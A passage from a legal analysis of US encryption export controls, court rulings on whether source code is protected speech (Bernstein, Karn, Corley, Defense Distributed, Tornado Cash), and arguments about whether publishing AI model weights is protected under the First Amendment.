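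In Section 3, Clinton wrote that the order did not create any right to administrative or judicial review. Presidents often put similar language in executive orders. It does not take away constitutional rights, so Junger could still argue that requiring a license for his code violated the First Amendment. But a company that merely thought an official had misapplied the order could not sue on the basis of the order itself.

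### The exemption for printed code

The interim rule exempted printed books containing encryption source code from the EAR, but not the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. The government had a reason to treat them differently, because paper cannot encrypt anything, and it would also have struggled to defend a ban on sending books abroad. But a scanner could turn the printed code back into electronic form, as someone had already shown.

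Philip Zimmermann released PGP in 1991. It spread around the world, and the government opened a criminal investigation into whether this broke the export rules. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's entire source code as a book. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) wrote that it would be "politically difficult" for the government to stop the export of a book that anyone could find in a library or bookshop, and that readers could scan the pages back into a computer. He was asking the State Department to give up its jurisdiction over the book, as it had already done for a textbook containing encryption code.

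In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, a message from the mathematics department at the University of Bremen, Hortmann (1995) described how to reconstruct the program from scans of the book. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but Hortmann observed that international distributors did not seem to have noticed.

The interim rule removed the doubt about books in December 1996, and PGP's publishers took advantage of it. In June 1997, before releasing version 5 of the program, they published its source code in 12 printed volumes with 6,000 pages of code. Activists bought a set, took it to Norway and began scanning. Their organizer, Ståle Schumacher, wrote on his website that everything about the project was "perfectly legal" and that neither Zimmermann nor his company was involved. The company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., cited the print exemption in its software licence and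 gave peer review as the purpose of the books. It also developed tools for printing code so that it was easier to scan.

By August 13, about two months after publication, Antonomasia (1997) had reported in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* that people in Europe had turned the books back into electronic source code. The exemption had let the complete program leave the country legally, though recovering it took some tedious work. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government was controlling a function, because the scanned program could encrypt messages just as well as the one on MIT's website. Only one group had to scan the 6,000 pages, because it could then post the result on a foreign server for everyone else. This weakens the best defence of the exemption, which is that most people would not do the scanning.

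Officials knew about this weakness and, in the preamble to the interim rule, reserved the option to control scannable printed code. Yet the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) still contained the exemption more than 13 years later, though by then public source code rarely needed it. A publisher could not realistically print model weights for scanning, since ten billion weights would fill more than 3,000 times as many pages as the activists scanned.

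### The relaxations since 2000

Key recovery never became the standard the administration wanted. In September 1999, the administration announced that companies could export products with keys of almost any length without key recovery. The January 2000 rule that let people post public source code after sending an email also loosened limits on commercial exports. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's summary, companies could export any encryption product to individuals and companies abroad, and retail products to foreign governments.

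In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration extended the email procedure to object code compiled from eligible public source code. The Federal Register's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) removed review requirements for less sensitive encryption products.

In September 2016 the government put public encryption source code outside the EAR, provided the publisher sent the email. In March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) eliminated reporting requirements for certain encryption items, so most publishers no longer have to send it.

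Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current rule, *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, public source code is outside the EAR. The publisher has to notify the bureau only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognized standards body has approved and that nobody has published. A student who posts a messaging program built on a standard cipher doesn't have to tell anyone, but if she adds a secret cipher she invented, she has to email the bureau the web address or a copy of the code.

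The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, describes public source code as free of control "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent", but doesn't mention that most code no longer needs a notification. The regulation is the better guide to what the law requires, though a cautious publisher might send the email anyway.

Under section 734.7(b) of the eCFR, published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it is public object code whose corresponding source code meets the requirements of section 742.15(b). Section 742.15(b) separately releases public source code from the EAR, though section 734.7(b) read alone seems to leave it controlled. A programmer can therefore post a compiled program along with its source code.

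A company that wants to give away a compiled mass-market program, such as an ordinary phone app, but keep the source code secret must first classify the program and file the required report, or ask the bureau to classify it. The program is no longer subject to the EAR once the company then makes it freely available. Using some open-source code in a product does not by itself remove the product from the EAR, because the bureau evaluates the new product as a whole.

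Today, publishing a program's source code also frees its object code from export controls, which is almost the reverse of the 1996 policy. The interim rule's one-time review covered the release of mass-market software in object code only, and companies that also wanted to release the source code had to meet extra requirements. Officials were more comfortable with programs that foreigners couldn't modify.

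### The order's legal standing

The government has dropped most of the controls but kept the order's reasoning. Section 742.15 still cites Executive Order 13026 and states that the government controls encryption software for its functional capacity, not for any information it may convey. The rule on posting encryption code online also remains, with an exception for public source code and matching object code. But the general definition of a commodity no longer includes its 1996 note on encryption. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines a commodity as any article, material or supply except technology and software.

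The order's legal basis has changed several times. The Export Administration Act expired in August 1994, and Clinton kept the export rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers in a declared emergency. He issued the 1996 order under the same emergency statute. President George W. Bush's *Executive Order No. 13222. Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (2001) continued the existing rules and orders. In 2016 the Commerce Department still listed the 1996 order among its legal authorities for the EAR.

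Congress gave the system a permanent basis again in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *§ 4826. Transition provisions* keeps existing export rules and orders in effect until the government modifies, replaces or revokes them under the new law. It lists actions under the 1979 Act, as continued by emergency powers, and under the EAR, so it appears to preserve Clinton's order, although he signed it under the emergency statute. Congress also repealed most of the 1979 Act, including the definition of "technology" that section 1(c) refers to, so the order's practical effect now comes mainly from the regulations.

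The 1996 memorandum instructed the Secretaries of Defense and State and the Attorney General to re-examine encryption controls once a new export statute was enacted. If the government could no longer control encryption adequately under the new statute, encryption was to go back on the Munitions List where the law allowed. The 2018 Act did not lead to that change, and the Commerce Department still regulates non-military encryption.

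## Other court rulings on whether code is speech

Two other people sued over the encryption rules before Junger did. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, won in the district court and then before an appeals panel, but the court of appeals withdrew the panel's opinion a few months later. Phil Karn, an engineer, lost his case. Judges have since applied the same arguments to software for copying DVDs, files for printing guns and a cryptocurrency service. Most of these judges have accepted that code can be speech, but the people who wanted to publish it have usually lost.

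### Bernstein in the district court

Bernstein wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules made no sense. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can turn back into the input. Programmers use these functions for routine jobs such as checking a file for errors, and Bernstein showed how to build a cipher using one. Judge Fletcher (1999) noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function. The code therefore couldn't encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

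The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the code, an academic paper about it, and a set of instructions that restated the code in English. In June 1995, after he sued, the department dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the instructions. This is hard to explain if its only concern was what a computer could do with the text, since the instructions were English prose.

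On April 15, 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss Bernstein's suit. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1996), she was the first US judge to rule that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She compared programming languages to German and French. She also remarked that even object code works as a language, because a compiler only translates the source program's ideas and commands into machine-readable form. Bernstein had not submitted any object code, so she did not need this remark to decide the case, and other courts do not have to follow it.

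In December 1996, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996) held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had signed an order moving encryption to the Commerce Department three weeks earlier, so Bernstein had to amend his complaint and argue the same question again about the new rules.

He won again in August 1997, in the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). Patel agreed with the government that encryption software is highly functional, but she called it "functional speech" and saw no reason why a useful idea should lose protection. Then she examined the licensing procedure, using three safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship:

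- The censor may hold up publication only for a brief, specified period.
- A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
- The censor must go to court to stop the publication, and must prove the case there.

The encryption rules had none of them. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. A refused applicant could not take the decision to court and could appeal only within the department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". The rules also gave officials no standard for deciding beyond national security and foreign policy interests.

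Patel was especially critical of the exemption for printed code. The government's lawyers argued that turning a printed program into working software took considerable skill, but conceded that distinguishing printed from electronic code would therefore stop only less skilled people. Patel thought this defeated the purpose of the rule, since the people who posed the greatest threat were also the most likely to make the effort.

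Bernstein lost one argument that matters for later export rules. He argued that the emergency statute behind the controls did not let the president restrict informational materials. The Northern District of California disagreed because the statute's exemption for such materials did not cover exports controlled under certain sections of the 1979 export law, and Clinton's order had placed encryption under those sections.

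Patel declared the licensing rules unconstitutional. Because the questions were new and difficult, she limited her injunction to Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. The injunction was on hold during the government's appeal.

### The Ninth Circuit panel and its withdrawn opinion

On May 6, 1999, a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, agreed with Patel by two votes to one. Fletcher's majority opinion was narrower than Patel's. She relied on statements from cryptographers that they use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to describe a method precisely enough for colleagues to test it. The government had offered no evidence against this.

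Fletcher therefore held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive. She said much software surely is not, and she gave no opinion on object code because nobody had shown her that cryptographers use it to express anything.

The government argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. Fletcher answered that source code cannot control a computer until someone compiles it, which is a weak reply given Judge Gwin's point about the single keystroke. She made a better argument that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that the government should not gain the power to license speech just because a computer can act on it. She added that if function were decisive, the Supreme Court would have begun the draft-card case by asking whether the burning card kept O'Brien warm.

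Fletcher focused on the almost unlimited discretion the rule gave officials over something people use for expression. A licensing scheme like that can be unlawful even if officials have no interest in the message, so she did not have to decide whether the rule was content-based. She cited a National Research Council report in which companies said they had a strong incentive not to criticise the export rules in public, because the same officials would decide their future applications. National security might have justified a prior restraint if publication would directly and immediately endanger the country, but the government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would do that.

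Although Fletcher's reasoning was about source code, she left Patel's declaration in place, including the part on object code. To separate the two kinds of code, she would have had to rewrite the regulations line by line, which she thought was the government's job.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He considered encryption source code "more like conduct than speech", because most people want it to keep messages secret and very few can read it. He would not have let Bernstein challenge the rules on behalf of everyone. But he thought Bernstein might well have a good claim about his own program, and would have sent the case back for Patel to consider it. Judge Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but said Nelson had a point, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

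Nelson and Fletcher disagreed largely about how many people use source code to express ideas, and nobody had figures. Nelson asserted that the "overwhelming majority" of people don't want to discuss source code. Fletcher replied that nothing in the record supported Nelson's conclusion that people rarely use it for expression. Both may have been right, since thousands of people can use a program without reading its code while a few hundred specialists normally use that code to explain their work.

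On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it and ordered a larger group of judges to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein kept challenging the amended rules, but Patel dismissed the suit in 2003 because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement.

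Bernstein persuaded two courts that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but neither decision is binding today. Patel's rulings came from a single district court and concerned regulations that the government has since replaced, and the Ninth Circuit opinion no longer counts as precedent, even in California. Judges can still draw on its reasoning, and 27 years later Judge Krause (2026) called the opinion "nonetheless illuminating" in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*.

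### Karn's book and diskette

Karn's case tested the difference between paper and disk more directly. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said he could export it freely. He then asked about a diskette with the same source code, and the department classified it as a munition.

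Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in *Karn v. Department of State* in March 1996, less than four weeks before Patel's first ruling. He assumed that the First Amendment protected the code together with its comments, the notes programmers write for human readers, but did not decide whether it would protect code without comments.

Richey then found the rule content-neutral because the government wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from getting encryption code in computer-readable form, not to suppress the information about cryptography on the diskette. He therefore applied the draft-card test, and the rule passed. He declined to second-guess the government's judgment that the spread of encryption products would harm the United States, because he regarded that as a foreign policy question for the president and his officials.

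With that question excluded, Karn could hardly win. His best argument was that the control on the diskette achieved very little, because anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code. A court cannot weigh that argument without examining the danger the rule was meant to reduce.

Karn appealed, but the appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over the export controls. The appeals court never ruled on his free-speech claim, and Karn later let the suit be dismissed, so Richey's opinion, like Patel's, does not bind other judges.

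### The DVD-decryption case

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had a more lasting result. Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could play them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two others wrote DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption. Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the program's source and object code on the magazine's website.

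Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools designed mainly to break copy protection. The trial judge ordered him to take the program down and not to link knowingly to other sites that offered it. In November 2001 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the order.

The court rejected the idea that code is unprotected because a computer can run it. It was also more generous to object code than Fletcher had been. If someone wrote a novel in ones and zeros, it reasoned, the novel would still be a novel, though most people would find it as hard to read as Sanskrit. Krause explains that the Second Circuit distinguished between the audiences a programmer might address:

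- **The computer.** The First Amendment never protects instructions to a machine.
- **The user.** It may protect what a program communicates to an ordinary user, but not if the user only sets the program going.
- **Another programmer.** The court presumed that it protects source code and object code alike, because a programmer can learn something from either.

The court held that DeCSS was speech because it conveyed information to programmers. But the law applied to DeCSS because it could instruct a computer to decrypt a DVD, a capability the court did not consider speech. The court therefore found the law content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

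Corley could not separate people who wanted to read DeCSS from people who wanted to use it. Anyone in the world could download the program with a click and pass it on just as quickly. The ban also denied access to programmers who only wanted to study it, but Corley had not suggested a narrower restriction that would keep the tool from everyone else. The court concluded that the ban did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

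Corley did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the decision still binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It is a strong precedent for banning the distribution of a particular kind of tool. It is less helpful to a government that wants to require a licence, because it did not involve the official discretion that had troubled Fletcher. Congress had written the prohibition and a judge had applied it, so no official could let one person publish DeCSS and refuse another.

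### Printed guns in the Fifth Circuit

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The State Department told the company to take them down while the department decided whether posting them required an arms export licence. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files many thousands of times. Defense Distributed sued in 2015.

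The district court refused to suspend the rule while the case went on. It assumed that the files were speech, found the rule content-neutral and thought it would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. In 2016 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one, without deciding the free-speech question. The majority reasoned that wrongly leaving the rule in place would delay the company's posting of its files, while wrongly suspending it would let the files stay online permanently, even if the government later won the case.

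Judge Edith Jones dissented. She considered the files speech and thought the licensing requirement was probably a prior restraint. Her objection to the majority's approach is serious because the government can make the same argument about permanence in any dispute over an online file. A court that always accepts that argument will let the government block publication for years without deciding whether the government has the right to do so.

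The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. Such a refusal does not imply that the justices agree with the lower court. In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let the company publish. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle stopped the files from going online under the settlement. In 2020 the government moved printable gun files to the Commerce Department's rules, which made them one of the two exceptions to the published exclusion. The litigation never produced an appellate ruling on whether the files are speech.

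### Printed guns in the Third Circuit

New Jersey raised the question again in July 2018, when its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing gun files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November the state made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in New Jersey who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer.

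Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group sued, and spent years arguing over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On February 12, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously ruled against them. Judge Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone seeking protection must show that the rule burdens an expressive use.

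To decide this, a court now has to look at several facts about the code:

- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what, if anything, it communicates

This is close to the approach that Fromer recommended in 2001. Krause also rejected the comparison between code and a musical score, which the Sixth Circuit had used to protect all source code in *Junger*. She argued that every use of a score is expressive, whereas people can write code to perform a task that expresses nothing. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she observed that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone to rob one, but the First Amendment does not protect the robbery.

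Her argument about scores is persuasive within its limits, but her bank robbery example is weaker. A robber does the harm while giving the lesson. Someone who posts a gun file has not yet made a gun, and a reader may never print one. Her example of aeronautical charts is a closer comparison, since pilots rely on them without thinking about what the chart-maker wanted to say. The Ninth Circuit had compared such charts to a compass and distinguished them from a book about mushrooms, which it regarded as "pure thought and expression".

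Defense Distributed also argued that its files were protected because they were information. Krause replied that the Supreme Court has never treated all information as speech. In a 2001 case about an illegally recorded phone call, for instance, the justices protected a person who passed on the recording, but that person did so to let others know what the speakers had said about a public issue.

The company lost because its complaint did not contain enough facts. The company listed file formats without saying which could program a printer or what they communicated. Some were plain text files about federal gun laws, and New Jersey had not restricted those files. The company alleged that the design files "do not self-execute" and were "mere information stores", which was a sensible answer to the charge that they were machinery, but it did not identify anyone who learned an idea from them. The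 trial judge had offered the company a chance to add such facts, and it had declined.

Krause therefore left open whether gun files are speech. She noted that design files might not fit the division between source code and object code. She also did not decide which level of scrutiny would apply or whether the New Jersey law was a prior restraint. Bloomberg Law reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for their code. That seems right for companies in the Third Circuit, which had not previously decided the question, but they will need evidence about how people use each program.

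In August 2026, the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) said the Third Circuit had created a split among the appeals courts, and asked whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), showed no decision on the petition by mid-October.

The Sixth and Third Circuits use different tests, but the split may be smaller than the company suggests. The Sixth Circuit protects source code without considering how a particular program is used, while the Third Circuit takes that use into account. Junger would probably have passed the Third Circuit's test too, since he wrote his program for a class and the government had conceded that scholars use encryption code to exchange ideas. The two courts would be more likely to disagree about a program that its author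 released only for people to run.

### Digital locks and Tornado Cash

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., has reasoned much as the Second Circuit did. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the engineer Andrew Huang wanted to distribute code that bypasses the locks on digital video. The court held that the 1998 copyright law was probably valid as applied to him, because the law targeted the act of breaking locks and not anything the code expressed.

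In 2024 the same court rejected a facial challenge to the law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on breaking locks, and the challengers argued that this made the Librarian a censor. The court disagreed because the ban applies to breaking a lock for any reason. Fletcher had refused to describe the encryption rules that way, so much can depend on whether a judge sees a rule as regulating tools or texts.

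The courts in the Tornado Cash cases said little about whether code is speech, though the cases are often cited in arguments about it. Tornado Cash is a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so outsiders cannot easily connect a deposit with a withdrawal. It runs on smart contracts, programs that operate automatically on a blockchain. Some of these contracts cannot be changed or stopped, even by the people who wrote them. The Treasury Department sanctioned the service in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers used it to launder money.

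In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled for a group of users. It held that the unchangeable smart contracts were not "property" under the emergency statute the Treasury had used, because nobody could own or control them. Since the court decided the case on the statute, it did not rule on whether the software was speech. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

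Roman Storm, one of the developers, did raise the First Amendment when federal prosecutors in New York charged him with money laundering, sanctions violations and running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges in September 2024. She accepted that writing code can be expressive, but held that the prosecution concerned what Storm had done with the code. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and could not agree on the other two charges. Because the prosecution was for operating a service, Failla's ruling does not settle whether the government could prosecute someone for publishing the service's source code.

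### The rulings compared

| Case | What the government regulated | Was it speech? | Test applied | Who won | Does it still bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, D.C. district court (1996) | Encryption source code on a diskette | Assumed, with its comments | Intermediate scrutiny | Government | No |
| *Bernstein*, California district court (1996–97) | Encryption software | Yes | Prior restraint | Bernstein | No |
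| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit (1999) | Encryption source code | Yes, as cryptographers use it | Prior restraint | Bernstein | No, withdrawn |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit (2000) | Encryption source code | Yes | None; sent back to the district court | Junger, on protection only | Yes, in the Sixth Circuit |
| *Corley*, Second Circuit (2001) | DVD-decryption program | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | Film studios | Yes, in the Second Circuit |
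| *Defense Distributed*, Fifth Circuit (2016) | Printable gun files | Not decided | Balance of harms | Government | Yes, but not on speech |
| *Green*, D.C. Circuit (2022) | Code for breaking digital locks | Treated as speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Government | Yes, in the D.C. Circuit |
| *Storm*, New York district court (2024) | Operation of Tornado Cash | Writing code can be; operating the service was not | None needed for conduct | Government | No |
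| *Van Loon*, Fifth Circuit (2024) | Tornado Cash smart contracts | Not decided | Meaning of "property" in the statute | Users | Yes, on the statute |
| *Defense Distributed*, Third Circuit (2026) | Printable gun files | Only if the publisher shows an expressive use | None reached | New Jersey | Yes, in the Third Circuit |

In most of these cases, the judges accepted or assumed that code can be speech but let the restriction stand because it targeted what the code does. The government has therefore had to justify its rules when courts treat code as speech, but courts have usually accepted the justification. No appellate opinion in the table that remains in force strikes down a restriction on code under the First Amendment.

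Bernstein is the main exception. He won because the judges looked at how much discretion the licensing officials had, without deciding whether the government had a good reason to control encryption. *Van Loon* is a different kind of exception because the users won without any ruling on speech. The Third Circuit has also departed from the usual order of argument by requiring the publisher to prove an expressive use before the government has to justify its restriction.

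## The argument that publishing weights is protected speech

There is no known court ruling on model weights, so people who think the First Amendment protects an open-weight release have to argue by analogy. Some start from the rulings on source code, and others from a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media, the needs of science or the rights of people who use AI. It matters which argument a court accepts, because a company releasing a chatbot and a university releasing a model that predicts protein shapes would not have equally strong cases under all of them.

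### From source code to weights

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, sent comments to NTIA for its report on open-weight models. CDT (2024) argued that appeals courts have consistently treated writing and publishing software as expressive, and that their reasoning likely covers a model's underlying code and may cover its other parts.

A regulator who argues that weights are unprotected because they make a computer do something is repeating an argument that Judge Gwin accepted in *Junger* but the Sixth Circuit later rejected.

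That removes one objection to protecting weights, but it doesn't show that they deserve protection. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, so anyone who wants to extend the ruling to weights has to show that they also express something. CDT conceded that weights "are not code", that they are closer to a very complex database, and that people cannot understand them directly. It acknowledged that the last point might matter, because the earlier courts had considered it important that some computer scientists could read code.

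CDT answered that weights are arguably more expressive than encryption software. Weights reflect patterns in a vast amount of human language or imagery, and people can draw on those patterns by running the model. A language model can help someone write a letter, for example, whereas an encryption program makes an existing letter unreadable.

Chilson and Whitehair's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to NTIA by the nonprofit Abundance Institute, borrows a comparison from Judge Patel's first *Bernstein* ruling. The holes in a player piano's paper roll direct the instrument, and no musician needs to read them, but Patel considered the music on the roll fully protected. Chilson and Whitehair argue that weights direct a computer in much the same way.

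The piano roll is a better comparison for a language model than it was for Bernstein's cipher, because the roll and the model both produce something for people to hear or read. Judge Krause refused to compare code to a musical score because every use of a score is expressive. One possible answer is that most uses of a chatbot produce text. But someone chose the tune on the roll, and nobody has chosen the sentences a model will write. A model working as an agent, editing files and running commands for hours, also looks much more like ordinary software.

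Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reject extending speech protection from code to weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. In their view, Bernstein's program was protected because he used it in a speech-like way, and nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. CDT can reply that people "read" weights by running the model. But *Junger* involved a different kind of reading, because a programmer reads the source code itself, while a chatbot's user reads only the model's output.

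CDT also overstated how helpful *Junger* is. It wrote that the Sixth Circuit had found the government's justification for the export rule inadequate, but the court sent the case back without deciding whether it was adequate.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the encryption controls in the 1990s, defended the principle again in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's hosted models. EFF wrote that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. It accepted that models raise new questions and that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. Much of its complaint was that the government had singled out one company without clear standards, even though other models had similar abilities.

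This resembles the argument that won for Bernstein, who did not have to prove that encryption was harmless. But a court will review an official's discretion under the First Amendment only if the official is licensing expression or something closely tied to it. To apply the argument to an open-weight release, EFF would therefore need the same premise as CDT.

If weights count as software and their function doesn't disqualify them from protection, this argument covers every model, including one that only predicts protein shapes. CDT's claim that weights are expressive because they reflect human language and imagery would cover only models trained on such material.

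### Paradis and the model as a compilation

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia Law School, thinks that treating weights as code confuses data with instructions. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) divides an AI system into its inputs, its outputs, the algorithms that do the calculating, and the model, by which Paradis means the weights. The algorithms are instructions, and the weights are the data they work on.

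One of his examples is temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness an algorithm adds when a chatbot chooses its words. Changing the temperature makes the answers more or less predictable, but it doesn't change any of the weights.

Paradis argues that courts usually treat a restriction on distributing instructions as a restriction on expressive conduct, which only has to pass intermediate scrutiny. This has given the government considerable room to punish people for spreading instructions on tax evasion or making illegal drugs, and he would let it regulate AI algorithms on similar terms. But because a language model's weights encode a body of writing, Paradis considers them "pure speech", like the writing itself, and argues that a law restricting their creation or distribution should face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher take nearly the opposite view and would protect the algorithms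 but not the weights.

Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to extend the argument from the training text to the weights. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the facial challenges, but a majority also explained how the First Amendment applies to a company's main feed. A company acts as an editor when it decides which posts to rank highly, label or block, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. The First Amendment protects those choices even though other people wrote the posts and software applies the company's rules. The majority described the protected activity as presenting "a curated compilation of speech originally created by others".

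According to Paradis, developers make similar choices when they decide what a model will learn from and how much each source should count. He points out that a language model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained on MSNBC's. The Chinese government seems to agree that such choices affect the opinions a model produces, since it audits training data as well as answers.

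In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) adds that developers exercise editorial control through training objectives and guardrails. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, and Barthold takes this as evidence that they attributed the pictures to the company's choices. But Paradis notes that Google appears to have caused the problem by rewriting users' requests behind the scenes. If so, the episode is evidence of editorial control over Gemini's outputs, but only weak evidence of editorial control over its weights.

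A government could argue that *Moody* is different because the Florida and Texas laws interfered with companies' choices about what to show. A licence requirement for models that are good at breaking into computers would apply equally to a model trained on Fox News and one trained on MSNBC. Paradis replies that laws on a language model's size or design still burden the people who compile it, just as a limit on the resolution of photographs would burden photographers. He could also point out that an editor isn't free if she can choose her articles but needs a licence to distribute the newspaper.

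That reply works only if the weights are a compilation in the relevant sense. A newspaper's readers see the articles and a platform's users see the posts, but a model's users don't normally see the training text. Paradis asks at what point encoding speech into a model would strip it of protection. A compressed file of a novel still contains the novel, while a table of its letter frequencies only describes it. Weights are somewhere between the two. The law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein object that no human writes weights or can read them. Paradis replies that people direct the training and that a digital image is also unreadable until software decodes it.

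Paradis draws support from copyright law, which protects a compiler's selection and arrangement even when the compiled material has no copyright of its own. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) suggests that copyright may not cover weights, because training sets their values with little direct human authorship. The paper doesn't address the First Amendment question, and notes that constitutional protection may require a different level of human control.

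The same paper describes developers who gather texts with a particular outlook and keep training a model until its answers tend to reflect that outlook. These developers have the best claim to be editors. A political party that trained a model to argue for its manifesto would have a stronger claim than a company that collected as much text as it could and filtered out the spam.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in her *Moody* concurrence. She asked whether a human being has made "an inherently expressive choice" when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful and remove them. In 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, relied on this concurrence when she refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI on First Amendment grounds. The case later settled. Barthold replies that a human choice anywhere in the process is enough, provided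 the final product is expressive. Jackson Pollock's paintings are undoubtedly protected, even though he did not know exactly where each drop of paint would land.

Paradis's conclusion that strict scrutiny applies is harder to defend than his claim that developers are editors. As he acknowledges, the majority in *Moody* did not decide whether laws on algorithmic moderation must pass strict scrutiny. Barthold also concedes that *Moody*'s discussion of editorial control was not strictly necessary to the ruling, though lower courts will probably follow it. In *Turner*, the Supreme Court treated cable companies as editors and still applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule about which channels they had to carry. A court could therefore agree with Paradis that developers are editors and still apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass.

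Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a model built for the game of Go or protein folding would get only the protection given to scientific data. His reasoning might extend to models trained on paintings or songs, although he doesn't make that claim. His argument does not depend on who publishes the model, so a company could use it as readily as a university.

### Weights in scientific exchange

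A university with a protein model could instead argue that it publishes weights as part of its research. In 2024 civil society groups and academics, led by CDT and the software nonprofit Mozilla, warned in a joint comment quoted in Lawfare that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

Suppose a research group reports that its model writes good rhyming verse and that a small set of its weights is responsible for the rhymes. Other researchers who have the weights can repeat the tests, switch off that set and see whether the rhymes disappear. If they have only the paper, they will need to train their own model, which may be expensive, and its weights will be different because training starts from nearly random numbers. Access to a hosted version would let them request poems but not examine the model's weights.

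Hosted access also gives the developer control over research on its models. CDT says AI companies have prevented outside studies that could reveal harms from their systems. Businesses that build on hosted models told CDT that developers change versions and terms so often that it is hard to keep their own products stable. Such changes would also make it hard for a scientist to repeat last year's experiment.

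The legal support for this argument comes mainly from Judge Fletcher's withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*. She compared source code to equations, and had no doubt that a court would have to scrutinise a rule requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations. To extend this reasoning to weights, researchers must show that they communicate through the weights, or at least that restricting the weights would also restrict their communication.

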